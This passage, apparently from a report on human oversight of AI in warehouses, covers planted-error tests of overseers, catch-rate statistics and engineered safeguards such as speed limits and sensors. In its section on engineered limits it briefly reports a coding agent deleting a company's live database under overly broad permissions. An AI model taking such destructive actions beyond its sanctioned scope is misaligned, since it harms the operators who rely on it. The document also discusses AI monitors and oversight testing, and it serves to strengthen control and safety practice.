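Planting targets can also raise the catch rate by making targets less rare. Becker and colleagues had students search for letters that appeared in few of the displays. When they added displays with a planted letter, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, with no measurable rise in false alarms. However, the planted displays made up a quarter of the total, which would be a heavy load at work.

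The benefit was also narrow. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O, but for some of them the researchers planted only one of the two letters. Detection of the other letter didn't improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain the result. An employer who plants only blocked aisles may therefore train overseers to spot only blocked aisles.

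#### A worked example

Suppose a safety manager plants 100 errors among a warehouse's real approval requests over ten weeks, and the overseers catch 70. The estimated catch rate is 70%, but another 100 errors would probably give a slightly different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of catch rates that fit the result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

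Here *p̂* is the share caught (0.7), *n* is the number planted (100), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 60% to 78%.

| Planted | Caught | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 70% | 65% to 74% |

If the manager then introduces a new prompt and the overseers catch 80 of the next 100 planted errors, that isn't good evidence of an improvement, because chance could easily produce a ten-point difference. To detect a rise from 70% to 80% reliably, she would need about 290 planted errors before the change and 290 after. The interval also treats the errors as independent and equally hard, so she should report different kinds of error separately if she has enough of each.

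She should also include correct but unusual cases, so that the test counts false alarms. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 errors and 100 clean cases give only a rough estimate of sensitivity, and that increasing the clean cases to 400 makes the estimate much more precise.

A planted error must be harmless if the overseer misses it. The software must block the action even if she approves it, the robot's "picker" should be a recording or a dummy, and a planted warning to a worker must never reach them. The manager should also plant errors throughout the AI's work, not just among the cases that a filter sends to people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes this for AI developers, so that the result includes errors that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers missed.

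#### Why planted errors may not resemble real ones

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport, where screeners detected 88% of such images on average. After correcting for how they picked the images, the researchers found that 34% looked wrong in some way. Some objects seemed to pass through others, and some scenes were implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

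Giveaways like these can inflate the score. Suppose the overseers catch 70 of the manager's 100 planted errors, including all 34 that look artificial. They then caught only 36 of the other 66, or 55%, which is a better guide to how well they catch real errors. Worse, overseers might learn to look for signs that an error was planted rather than for danger.

Even realistic planted errors cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. An employer can look for others by auditing real cases afterwards. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe such an audit at 16 clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of those, 67 appeared in the final records, so the clinicians had kept out 48, or 42%. This catch rate comes from real work, but experts had to review all those visits to measure it, and they could count only the errors they recognised.

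A test also does little good if nobody uses the results. In 2016, GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that some airports had not been sending their planted-image results to the national database, which limited the results' use in training. Government inspectors also test US airport checkpoints covertly, and GAO's *Aviation Security* notes that these tests found deficiencies in screeners' performance in 2017. A warehouse could run a similar test by placing a dummy in an aisle without warning and timing the response. This would cover all four steps, including whether the overseer dares to press the button.

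### Measures that do not depend on attention

Some measures protect workers even if the overseer notices nothing.

| Measure | How it protects | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Gives people more time and reduces the force of a collision | Pressure to raise the limit |
| Fenced zone | Keeps people out of the machine's reach | Entry for repairs, defeated locks |
| Hard limit on pace | Stops the software from setting a higher target | A limit that is already too high |
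| Independent sensor | Detects a person without relying on the AI | Dirt, blind spots, faults it shares with the AI |

The effect of a speed limit is the simplest to calculate. A robot that would reach a picker in 1.3 seconds takes 2.7 seconds at half the speed, and it hits with a quarter of the energy if she doesn't get away. The drawback is that each trip takes twice as long.

In the warehouse with 20 dangerous robot errors a year, about eight got past the overseer. Raising the catch rate from 62% to 75% through prompts, rotation and practice would be a large improvement by the standard of these experiments, but five errors a year would still get through. If the employer instead added a sensor that fails one time in ten, independently of the overseer, fewer than one a year would get through. The employer could do both, but should add the sensor first.

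Hossain and colleagues found a similar gap in software. When their monitor blocked forbidden actions itself instead of informing a person, the share of one agent's test runs that included an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. With the best of their prompts, people still approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. The two figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large.

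If hard limits prevent algorithmic management software from setting a target above 100 items an hour or counting breaks as idle time, no manager has to catch it doing so. A manager can still review individual warnings, but the pickers' safety no longer depends on her finding time to review all 300 each week.

Engineered limits can weaken too. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found preset limits on what the agent may touch in 16 of 21 commercial agent systems. Users often widen these limits by clicking "always allow", and the systems offer no good way to narrow them again. The paper attributes a coding agent's deletion of a company's live database in July 2025 to limits that were too broad. In a warehouse, the equivalent is a speed limit that someone raises for the Christmas rush and never lowers. Somebody with authority has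 to check the limits regularly, but that takes only an hour a month.

### What a person still adds

Fences and sensors work against dangers that people have foreseen. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in one AI agent system, suggests how people deal with the rest. Many of the incidents involved output that was wrong but looked plausible. People discovered about 70% of the incidents by looking at the results as a user would, while automated tests found almost none. In hindsight, an audit would not have prevented any of the incidents the first time, but it would have stopped 87% from recurring. The developers then built a program that checks daily for the known patterns, but it recognised none of the four test incidents they had kept out of its design.

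Since these are only the incidents that somebody eventually discovered, 70% isn't a catch rate. The errors also went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. That delay may be acceptable for a faulty report, but this kind of discovery is too slow to protect workers from a moving robot. It does work for near misses and strange behaviour that haven't hurt anyone yet, provided that workers can report them and someone follows up.

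People are also needed for decisions that have no technically correct answer. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness among the overseer's tasks. A sensor can measure how fast a picker works, but a person has to decide what pace is too fast and whether a slow week after a bereavement should count against the worker.

Human oversight and engineered safeguards work best in sequence. A picker notices that robots cut a corner when a certain door is open, and reports it. An engineer then fits the door with a switch that slows the robots whenever it is open. Nobody has to watch that corner anymore, so the overseer can look for hazards no one has thought of.
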